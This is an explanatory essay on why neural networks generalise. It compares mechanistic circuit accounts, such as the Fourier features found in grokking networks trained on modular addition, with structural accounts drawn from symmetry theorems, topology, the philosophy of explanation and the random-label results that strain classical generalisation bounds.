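# Mechanistic and structural explanations of why neural networks generalise

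## Generalisation, grokking and two ways to explain them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training uses examples to set these numbers. The trained network is useful because it generalises, meaning that it gives correct answers on inputs that were not among the examples. This is puzzling because designers choose how the network learns but never write down what it should learn, and modern networks have more than enough parameters to store every example separately. Yet they so often generalise instead of only memorising. Researchers have tried to explain this in two ways. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the trained network, what each does and how they produce the right answer together. A structural explanation derives the behaviour from a mathematical constraint or regularity, such as a symmetry of the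 task or the overall size of the weights, without referring to particular parts.

### A table of sums with most of it hidden

Arithmetic modulo 113 uses only the numbers from 0 to 112, and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table of sums has 113 rows and 113 columns, or 12,769 cells. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30 per cent of these cells (the training data) and kept the rest as test data. Accuracy on the test data measures generalisation.

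The network gets each number as a bare symbol, with no hint that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It has to fill in the blanks from the pattern of the other cells, much as one solves a Sudoku. For each pair it produces 113 scores, one for every possible answer, and the highest score counts as its answer. A loss function condenses the scores on all the training cells into a single number, which is low when the correct answers score far above the others. Training by gradient descent then works in small steps. At each step a program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

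θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient (the list of those slopes) and η for the step size. Training starts from random parameter values and takes thousands of steps. Many set-ups add weight decay, a term that steadily shrinks all the parameters.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, task and update rule in this procedure are all explicit, and that anyone can record every weight at every step. The result is hard to understand because these components interact in complex ways.

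The loss does not depend on the hidden cells. There are nearly 9,000 of them with 113 possible entries each, so the number of tables that fit the training data perfectly is 113 multiplied by itself nearly 9,000 times, and only one of those tables is addition. A network that memorised the training cells, storing them and learning nothing else, would have perfect training accuracy but would get a hidden cell right only about once in 113 tries. If a network generalises instead, something besides the fit to the training data must have favoured the right table. This is usually called inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others.

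### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported networks that memorised their training data and generalised only much later. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with about 400,000 parameters on tables of many operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy, measured on the other half, barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near the millionth. For most of the run, the network appeared to have memorised the training half and stopped learning. Power and colleagues called this late jump in test accuracy, long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, grokking.

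Grokking typically occurred when the network had barely enough training data to generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together. On some tables the network never generalised within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even when trained on 95 per cent of the cells. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Grokking is useful mostly as a laboratory case, because it separates fitting the data from generalising, which usually happen together, by enough time to study each on its own.

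### Circuits and ablation

Once a network generalises, researchers can look inside it for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, defines a circuit as part of the graph of all the network's computations. The nodes are internal features or components such as layers, and the edges are the routes by which information passes between them.

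A pattern in the weights only suggests that such a circuit exists. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. The circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when they overwrite everything outside it. Showing necessity is not enough, because removing the input layer would ruin any behaviour without explaining it. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits rarely pass both tests. They typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, partly because large networks often have several redundant routes to the same answer.

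The addition network gave a much cleaner result. Nanda and colleagues found that its internal signals were waves and that it relied on just five of the 56 possible frequencies. Ablating those five reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

### Two explanations of one network

The waves are easier to understand if one pictures a dial with 113 marks. Each number is an angle on the dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. Adding angles on a circle automatically handles the wrap-around that makes modular arithmetic awkward to memorise. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the first layer turns each number into sines and cosines of such angles, the middle layers combine them and the last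 layer reads off the sum. Representations of this kind are called Fourier features.

That is a mechanistic explanation, and it bears directly on generalisation because adding angles works the same way for every pair of numbers, including pairs left out of the training data. A network that adds angles will therefore get the hidden cells right too.

The structural explanation starts from the table, where raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. Such shifts form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the output of a certain kind of network does not change when a finite group acts on its input, then the network's weights must match the harmonics of that group, up to a linear transformation. For shifts around a circle, the harmonics are sines and cosines.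 The proof does not describe individual neurons or how one layer feeds the next. We can therefore know, without inspecting a network, that it must use these features if it respects the symmetry and meets the theorem's conditions.

Marchetti and colleagues apply their theorem to single fully connected layers, to a specialised type known as spectral networks and, "to an extent", to ordinary deep networks. It does not directly cover a transformer that adds numbers. The addition table alone does not force a network to use Fourier features either. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point to networks that fill in every cell correctly with weights that are not concentrated on a few waves. Their proof that networks learn Fourier features also requires the network to have the largest possible gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring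 wrong answer for a given size of weights. The mathematics therefore shows that a network of a given design will use these features if training also favours a particular kind of solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still listed a precise theoretical explanation of how Fourier features emerge as an open problem.

The two explanations also answer different what-if questions. Knowing the circuit helps predict what would happen if an experimenter overwrote one of the five frequencies in this particular network. It helps much less with the next network, because, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit for the same table. The structural argument can be used to predict what would happen if the table itself were different. If addition were replaced with the operation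 of another group, the features should become the harmonics of that group, as Morwani and colleagues proved for their networks. Philosophers call this kind of relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that the explained fact would have been different if the explaining fact had been different.

### What "why does it generalise?" asks

Asking why a neural network generalises can mean two things. The constitutive question is how the trained network computes the right answer on a new input. The etiological question is why training produced a network that does this, and why it did so when it did. The distinction comes from philosophy of science, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with memory. How humans encode memories of events is a constitutive question, answered by breaking the capacity into its components. How a person comes to have such memory is an etiological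 question, answered by citing causes such as the growth of the hippocampus and exchanges between parent and child.

A complete account of the angle-adding circuit could leave the etiological question unanswered. Someone could know every connection in Nanda and colleagues' trained network and still not know why it took around 10,000 training steps to generalise rather than a few hundred. Morwani and colleagues observe that mechanistic studies typically do not explain why training arrives at the representations they find. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes the same point about grokking: existing studies show which circuits a network has after it generalises, but do not explain how long generalisation is delayed.

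The distinction between mechanistic and structural explanations does not match the distinction between constitutive and etiological questions. Nanda and colleagues also followed their circuit through training and found that it had formed well before test accuracy jumped, so their mechanistic account is partly etiological. The theorem of Marchetti and colleagues is structural but not etiological, because it applies to any suitable network that has the symmetry, however the network came to have it. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, which sorts the explanations that researchers have offered for grokking and other phenomena, accordingly treats temporal scope and mode of analysis as separate axes. Two papers that seem to disagree about why a network generalises may be addressing different questions.

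### Whether an answer without parts is enough

A real disagreement remains once the questions are separated. Suppose a theorem or law correctly implies that a network will generalise, but doesn't refer to anything inside the network. The disagreement is over whether someone who knows the theorem or law understands why the network generalises, or has only a good description and a reliable forecast.

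*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that shows how a regularity arises from a system's causal structure, and therefore where to intervene. Philosophers contrast this with descriptive models, which do not aim to capture that structure. Williams and colleagues allow that there are many kinds of explanation, but supporters of mechanistic explanation can easily use the contrast to criticise structural work, which they think lacks such a causal account. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) concedes that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training data, may summarise behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism.

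In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) takes the opposite view, using an example that goes back to work by Olah in 2014. Points lie along a line, with those in the middle belonging to one class and those at both ends to another. A network with one smooth unit per layer can stretch and squeeze the line, but it cannot change the order of the points, however many layers it has. The middle therefore stays between the ends, and no single cut-off separates the classes. With two units in a layer, separation becomes possible. We can understand why the smaller network fails without inspecting its weights, because no weights would have worked. The outcome depends counterfactually on the number of units, and Rabiza holds that this dependence makes the account an explanation rather than a mere correlation.

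This is hard to fault as an explanation of failure, but explaining successful generalisation requires more. Two units make the right classification possible, but this does not show that training will find it. Similarly, the existence of a correct table of sums does not show that a network will learn it. A structural explanation of generalisation has to establish that the right function is preferred as well as available. Simon and colleagues think that theory can show this. They compare the study of circuits to biology and their own programme, "learning mechanics", to physics, and they see leaving out most of the detail as a merit of such a theory.

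Explaining generalisation matters to people who want to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Unlike the hidden cells in a table of sums, the inputs that a language model will meet cannot all be checked. Barez and colleagues list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the main things that developers do not understand about the systems they build. Confidence about those situations requires more than a record of past answers. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires a functional understanding of the whole system, and hence a search for mechanisms. Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory will identify the variables that regulators and developers should monitor. So far both approaches are weakest for language models in unfamiliar situations, where they are most needed. Barez and colleagues warn that components outside a known circuit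 may handle edge cases, and the theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

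## What makes something a mechanistic or a structural explanation

Whether a theorem can explain why a network generalises depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have debated for decades. Many once held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws of nature and a description of the circumstances. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, retell a famous example that counts against this view. When the sun stands at an angle θ, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length l, and tan θ = h/l. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height and the angle explains why the shadow is that long. One can derive the pole's height just as strictly from the shadow's length and the angle, but that derivation does not explain why the pole is that tall.

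One response was to require that explanations trace causes. Mechanists developed this into the view that an explanation should show how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. Defenders of structural explanation think the requirement excludes good explanations that rely mainly on mathematics.

### Parts, activities and the mapping requirement

In an influential 2000 definition, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many rival definitions followed, and many mechanists have since settled on a minimal one. It holds that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that are responsible for the phenomenon because of how their activities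 and interactions are organised.

A mechanism differs from a heap in that its parts are organised. The mass of a sand pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. In the greenhouse effect, by contrast, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the ground sends energy back as infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it. The warming depends on which part does what, and in what order. A mechanism is also always a mechanism of a particular phenomenon, and that phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. The same component of a neural network can therefore be part of the circuit for one behaviour and irrelevant to another.

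This still leaves open which mathematical models explain anything. In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed a requirement for models in neuroscience. The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. One of their examples is a model of finger movements. If someone wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and keeps speeding up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model describes this with one equation:

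dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and the ratio b/a falls as the movement gets faster. Parallel movement corresponds to φ = π, which is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, so the equation predicts the switch. But a and b do not stand for anything in the brain or the muscles, and Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the switch without explaining it.

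By this standard, the angle-adding circuit in the addition network is a good candidate for an explanation, because its variables stand for internal signals that Nanda and colleagues measured and ablated. A formula that predicts a language model's error from its size does not meet the standard, however accurate it is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the study of circuits as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations, although there is dispute over whether the field finds them.

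An explanation can meet the mapping requirement without including every detail. Critics have often taken mechanists to believe that more detail always makes an explanation better, but Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, regards this reading as a myth that Craver and Kaplan have since dispelled.

### Explanation by constraint

A mother has 23 strawberries and three children. Whenever she tries to share the strawberries equally without cutting any, she fails. Someone could trace the path of every strawberry in every attempt and so give a complete causal history of each failure. This would leave out the most important point, that no attempt could have succeeded, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

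Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, uses this example to argue that some explanations of physical facts are not causal. Lange calls mathematical facts "modally stronger" than causal laws, meaning that they hold with a stricter kind of necessity. For example, gravity might have weakened with distance at a different rate, but 23 could not have been divisible by 3. A distinctively mathematical explanation shows that the explained fact had to be so in this stricter sense. It may also use ordinary facts, such as the number of strawberries, if everyone understands them as part of the task at issue. Lange later grouped such cases under explanation by constraint.

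Lange uses the puzzle of the bridges of Königsberg to distinguish mathematical explanations from causal ones. In 1735 nobody could walk through the town and cross every bridge exactly once. A walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the start and the end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. Königsberg had four pieces of land, one with five bridges and three with three, so the walk was impossible. If everyone had failed because a gunman was ready to shoot anyone who tried, the explanation would have been an ordinary causal one. Lange allows that mathematical explanations can mention causes, but he claims that their explanatory force doesn't come from those causes and that they provide a kind of understanding that causal explanations cannot.

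Philippe Huneman's theory of structural explanation extends this to whole classes of systems. Huneman argues that in a structural explanation, a mathematical fact constrains every system that fits a certain mathematical description, and the behaviour follows from that constraint whatever mechanism each system has. In other explanations, such as that of the flagpole, mathematics often just represents physical quantities. Marchetti and colleagues' theorem, which derives the form of a network's weights from a symmetry, is a structural explanation.

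Laura Felline argues that some phenomena in fundamental physics have no underlying mechanism, but that physicists can still explain them structurally, by showing that they follow from the mathematical structure of the theory. However, she thinks that mechanistic and structural explanations both fit into one general account. Neural networks are an easier case than fundamental physics because every trained network has parts that compute its output, so a structural explanation of its behaviour never has to stand in for a missing mechanism.

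### When showing that details do not matter is the explanation

Some explanations leave out details and show why those details can be left out. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice call these minimal model explanations. Their main example is a toy fluid in which identical particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few fixed rules. On a large scale, the toy fluid flows much as water does, but the model fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement because the grid does not correspond to anything in water.

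Batterman and Rice hold that a toy fluid can explain the large-scale behaviour of real fluids despite its differences from them, provided that someone also shows why those differences have no effect at that scale. Physicists can show this with renormalisation, which repeatedly averages a system over larger blocks and tracks which features remain. Listing the features that all the fluids share would not be enough, because that would not explain why only those features matter.

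Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross found comparable cases in neuroscience. In many brain areas, a neuron's response is roughly its input divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours, although the biology behind the division seems to vary. Chirimuuta argues that we can explain why the same formula recurs by what the division achieves, such as removing redundancy from the signals. Ross discusses neurons that can begin firing at arbitrarily low rates. They differ in molecular make-up, but mathematicians can reduce the detailed equations for each to the same simple model. The reduction shows why the molecular differences do not affect this behaviour.

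Mechanists can accept much of this, since a mechanistic explanation should also omit details that make no difference to the phenomenon. *Rules to Infinity* argues that explanations by renormalisation, like all explanations, show how one thing depends on another because of some objective relation between them. But minimal models explain something that no single mechanism can. A full account of the molecules in one pipe of water does not show why water, oil and a toy grid flow alike. Similarly, a full account of one neural network does not show why many differently trained networks learn the same features. A minimal model explanation would need a proof or an experiment showing that the differences between those networks do not matter; merely ignoring them would not be enough.

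### The reversal objection

Craver and Povich's main objection to Lange starts from the flagpole problem. They restate each of his examples as an argument with an empirical premise and a mathematical one. They then swap the empirical premise with the conclusion and negate both, leaving the mathematical premise unchanged.

| | Lange's example | Its reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did Mary fail to share her strawberries equally among her three children? | Why doesn't Mary have 23 strawberries? |
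| Empirical premise | She has 23 strawberries. | She shared her strawberries equally among her three children. |
| Mathematical premise | 23 is not divisible by 3. | 23 is not divisible by 3. |

Both arguments are valid. The reversed one gives an excellent reason to believe that Mary does not have 23 strawberries, but it does not explain why she doesn't, which depends on how many she picked or bought. Craver and Povich reverse all of Lange's other examples in the same way. A successful walk across every bridge exactly once would be evidence about the layout of Königsberg, but the decisions of the town's authorities would explain it.

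Since both arguments use the same mathematical fact, the fact's necessity cannot be what makes one of them an explanation. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction of explanation must come from facts about the world, such as that Mary's pile is the source of the children's portions, or that the layout of a town determines which walks are possible. Without such facts, Lange's account cannot distinguish explaining something from giving evidence for it. For example, a fossil of Archaeopteryx is evidence that the animal existed but does not explain why it existed.

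Lange replied in 2018 that his account already excludes the reversals. In a genuine case, people understand the empirical fact to be part of the task or arrangement. If Terry cannot untie his shoelace because it contains a trefoil knot (a knot that can't be undone without cutting), the knot is part of the task. In the reversal, the fact that Terry unties his shoelace is supposed to explain why it doesn't contain a trefoil knot. Lange denies that the untying is part of the arrangement in the same sense.

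Craver and Povich had anticipated this defence. One can ask, "Why doesn't Terry have a trefoil knot in the shoelace he untied?", and the untying becomes part of what the question is about. Povich (2020), in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, argues that Lange has no good way to rule out such questions. Lange can stipulate that they do not count, which looks ad hoc. Or he can say that having the knot really belongs to the essence of the task, but then he needs a strong theory of essences and can no longer rely on what people understand by the question.

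Povich seems right that necessity alone does not make an explanation run in one direction. This does not refute mathematical explanation in general, which Povich himself accepts. His account requires the physical fact to depend counterfactually on the mathematical one, because of an objective relation between them. Craver and Povich also grant that every mechanism has to work within the limits of mathematical possibility. Anyone who offers a theorem as an explanation therefore has to say what, apart from the mathematics, gives the explanation its direction.

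### Are these explanations causal in disguise?

Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, raise a different objection, that Lange makes explanations look mathematical by moving causal facts from the answer into the question. For example, the usual answer to why honeybees build hexagonal cells is that saving wax gave bees an evolutionary advantage, and that a hexagonal grid divides a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. Lange classifies this explanation as causal because it includes natural selection. But if the question is why the combs are hexagonal, given that bees build the most economical ones, the answer consists of geometry alone, and Lange classifies it as distinctively mathematical.

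Jha and colleagues also argue that Lange applies his distinction inconsistently. A theorem of topology implies that at every moment some pair of opposite points on the earth's surface has the same temperature and pressure. Lange treats the theorem as a distinctively mathematical explanation of this fact. When gas spreads from a single point, its concentration forms a bell-shaped curve, which follows mathematically from the rotational symmetry of the process. Lange treats this explanation as causal because the symmetry comes from the behaviour of the particles. However, the theorem assumes that temperature and pressure vary continuously from place to place, which is also a physical assumption. Jha and colleagues conclude that either every application of mathematics becomes distinctively mathematical once someone rewords the question, or all these explanations are causal.

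Craver and Povich had shown how to do the same with the flagpole. If the question already includes the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, the explanation of the shadow's length only has to add trigonometry.

In *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations* (2025), Lange rejects these objections. He denies that he classifies the cases inconsistently or manipulates the questions. He also denies that his account turns every causal explanation that uses mathematics into a mathematical one, or makes mathematical explanations too common or too insubstantial to teach philosophers anything. In *Complements, Not Competitors*, Andersen argues that we need not choose between causal and non-causal explanations, because they complement each other once we divide what we want to explain more finely. For example, natural selection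 explains why bees save wax, and geometry explains why saving wax leads to hexagons.

That division works well for neural networks, as long as we don't mistake the mathematical part for the whole explanation. The proof by Morwani and colleagues explains well why a network with the largest possible gap between right and wrong answers, for the size of its weights, uses Fourier features. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a network, which may be most of what someone wanted to know. The objection by Jha and colleagues is therefore useful even if Lange can answer it, because it draws attention to how much an explanation assumes in its premises.

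In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, not causal ones. If so, the objection has less force against explanations of how a finished network maps inputs to outputs. It would still apply to training, which unfolds in time and could have gone differently.

### One hidden unit and two classes

Rabiza's example of points on a line makes it possible to check these ideas by hand. It comes from Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), where the two classes are these intervals:

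A = [−1/3, 1/3]  B = [−1, −2/3] ∪ [2/3, 1]

The network has one hidden unit, a single number computed between its input and its output. This number is h(x) = σ(wx + b), where w and b are parameters and σ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid. The network assigns a class according to whether h(x) is above or below a cut-off. As x goes from −1 to 1, h(x) rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, so h(0) is never outside the range from h(−1) to h(1). To classify −1 and 1 correctly, the network must put h(−1) and h(1) on the same side of the cut-off. h(0) is then on that side too, so the network misclassifies 0, which belongs to A.

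More layers do not help if each has only one such unit, because composing monotonic functions gives another monotonic function. If the inputs are spread evenly over the three intervals, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, which the network reaches by misclassifying one half of B. With two units in the same layer, one can switch on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2. Among inputs from the two classes, only members of A then switch on exactly one unit.

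Rabiza analyses the failure using the philosopher Daniel Kostić's four conditions for one fact to explain another topologically. A topological explanation relies on properties, such as connectivity or dimension, that stay the same under stretching and squeezing.

1. The explaining fact is topological. Here, the network has one hidden unit, which makes its internal representation one-dimensional.
2. The explained fact is empirical. Here, the network fails to classify the data accurately.
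3. If the topological fact had been different, the empirical fact would have been different too. Rabiza says that a network with two or more units would classify the data accurately.
4. The topological fact answers the question of why the empirical fact holds. Here, the number of hidden units answers the question of why the network fails.

The third condition needs more care than Rabiza gives it, because a second unit makes success possible but doesn't ensure that training achieves it. Olah notes that tangled spirals can be very hard for a network to separate even when a solution exists.

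The failure depends both on having only one unit and on that unit being monotone, meaning that its output never switches between rising and falling as its input increases. A single non-monotone unit that computes |x| would send A to the interval from 0 to 1/3 and B to the interval from 2/3 to 1, so a cut-off at 1/2 would separate them. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) proves a similar result for two interlocked rings in three dimensions. Networks with three monotone units per layer can never separate the rings perfectly, however deep they are. Networks of the same width can succeed if they have non-monotone units or connections that skip a layer. A skip connection lets a network build |x| from monotone pieces, because |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

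The example also withstands the reversal objection, partly because of facts outside the mathematics. If a network of this type separates A from B, we can infer that it has more than one hidden unit. But its success does not explain how many units it has, because the designer chose the number before training began, and that order of events determines the direction of explanation.

Few structural explanations are clearer than this one, but it does not show that structure can explain without a mechanism. The number of units and how they respond are facts about how the mechanism is organised, so a mechanist could accept the same explanation. Rabiza acknowledges that the causal structure and the topology coincide in such a small network, and bases the case for structural explanations of larger networks on those networks' complexity.

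The example also does not explain generalisation, only a failure to fit. The argument applies equally to training inputs and new inputs, so a network with one unit will fail on the training data too if that data includes points from all three intervals.

Some other work that Rabiza reviews comes closer to explaining generalisation. Gabrielsson and Carlsson studied the first layer of image-recognition networks, whose filters each respond to a small visual pattern. The filters tended to form a loop of edge detectors at different angles, and networks with a clearer loop generalised better. They then trained otherwise identical networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters or left free to learn. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the other two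 groups. This is evidence that the loop improves generalisation rather than merely accompanying it, although nobody tested the effect of removing a loop that a network had already learned.

Olah has since become less enthusiastic about the approach. In a comment signed colah3 (2025), in *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah reported not having "gotten that much traction out of it" in a decade of trying to understand networks, and having found circuits more useful.

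### What it takes to understand

An explanation can be correct without giving anyone much understanding, and philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires. Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning one they know how to use. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without calculating exactly. Kareem Khalifa sees understanding as closer to scientific knowledge of explanations, so that people understand a phenomenon better when they know more of the correct explanations and how these fit together. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as a grasp of what depends on what, which lets a person work out how the outcome would change if something else did.

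None of these accounts requires an explanation to identify parts. Someone who follows the argument about the single hidden unit can tell that ten more layers of the same kind would not help and that a unit computing |x| would. On Grimm's account, that person understands the failure. On Khalifa's account, it is better to have both kinds of explanation, since each adds to what one knows. De Regt's account could count against either kind, because a list of thousands of components or a proof too long to take in as a whole might be correct and still leave a reader unable to anticipate anything.

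### Five tests for the cases ahead

Both sides most readily accept the test of counterfactual dependence, which is to ask whether the network would still have generalised if the explaining fact had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Ablating a circuit can provide evidence that generalisation depends on it. For a structural fact, researchers can change the data or the training method and retrain, or prove that the outcome had to change. Rabiza warns that changing one topological property without changing others is often difficult.

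An explanation must also go from cause to effect. Marchetti and colleagues derive the form of a network's weights from the symmetry of its output, but within the trained network, the weights produce the output, so their theorem does not explain how the network comes to respect the symmetry. It could help explain why the weights have this form, but only together with a reason why training favours a network that respects the symmetry.

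An account may describe the actual system or only a possible one, a distinction Craver draws for mechanisms. Setting a network's weights by hand so that it adds numbers shows one way a network could add, but a trained network may do it differently. Theorems that assume infinitely many neurons or perfectly completed training raise the same problem. They explain a real network only if it is close enough to those conditions for the conclusion to hold.

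Structural explanations have an advantage in stability across systems. An explanation is stable if it still holds when researchers change the random starting weights, the architecture or the task. Circuit explanations can be less stable, as the networks that learned modular addition illustrate, but a circuit can still correctly explain the network in which researchers found it.

New predictions guard against explanations that people adjusted to fit known results. Researchers might use a circuit to predict the effect of an untried ablation, or a law of grokking to predict the delay at a new setting of weight decay. But successful prediction alone is not enough for an explanation. In another study that Rabiza reviews, Corneanu and colleagues used the topology of correlations between image-recognition networks' internal signals to estimate the networks' test accuracy without test data, with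 errors between 4.6 and 8.45 per cent. They did not establish whether changing that topology would change the accuracy.

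## Random labels, double descent and bounds on test error

Statisticians had a structural explanation of generalisation long before anyone looked for circuits. It relied on the size of the function class, the set of functions a model can compute with some setting of its parameters. If the class is small, few of its functions can fit a large training set by luck, so one that does has probably captured a real pattern. This explanation applies however the model is trained.

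In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this idea into a theorem about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate on new data and on its training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class of models is guaranteed a small gap, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its capacity is finite. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, and a lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. The theorem assumes that training data and new data are independent draws from the same source. For modern networks, the resulting upper bounds on the error rate are usually vacuous, because they are 100 per cent or more.

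### The same networks on true and random labels

The explanation could still hold if training reaches only a small part of the class, and that part is simple enough for the theorem to apply. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels of standard image collections with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand categories.

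| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised nearly all the random labels in only a small multiple of the usual training time. Test accuracy was at chance, because random labels have no relationship to the images. On CIFAR-10, the networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

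On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, number of parameters and training method were the same. A valid bound on the gap that depends only on these three things must be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. An explanation therefore has to involve the data, or something about the trained network that depends on the data.

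Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any n outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. In the case of images, a weighted sum of the pixels gives each image its own position on a line, and the network has one unit per image that switches on just before that position. One can then set the output weights in order along the line, choosing each to make the output correct for its own image, because a unit has no effect on earlier images. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough, and the small Inception network in the experiments had 1.65 million.

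The experiment also rules out two standard refinements of the classical theory. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels. These networks can fit random labels, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much replacing a single training example can change a trained model. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two runs either.

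Regularisation, another candidate explanation, helps, but the networks generalise without it. The term covers methods such as weight decay that push training towards simpler functions. Switching off both weight decay and random cropping of the training images lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, which is still about 600 times chance. With weight decay on, the small Inception network could still memorise random labels on CIFAR-10, although another network, AlexNet, could not.

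None of this contradicts the theorem of 1971. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees success for small classes but doesn't predict failure for large ones. That guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and a large class may do very well on the sources people use. But the theorem's conditions don't hold for these networks, so it can't explain why they generalise.

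### Counting only the networks that training finds

After 2016, many theorists looked for bounds that took training into account. A common approach was to consider only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, since gradient descent seemed more likely to find these. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, stopping when the network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as many images, the test error fell to a little over a third of its previous value, but two of the leading bounds grew almost fivefold because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more to fit. The effect was weaker when each training step used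 more images, but a bound that can rise while the test error falls does not explain why the error falls.

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, a technique that nearly all these bounds use. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once, and therefore for whichever one training produces. They construct cases in which the technique fails even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which have very low test error.

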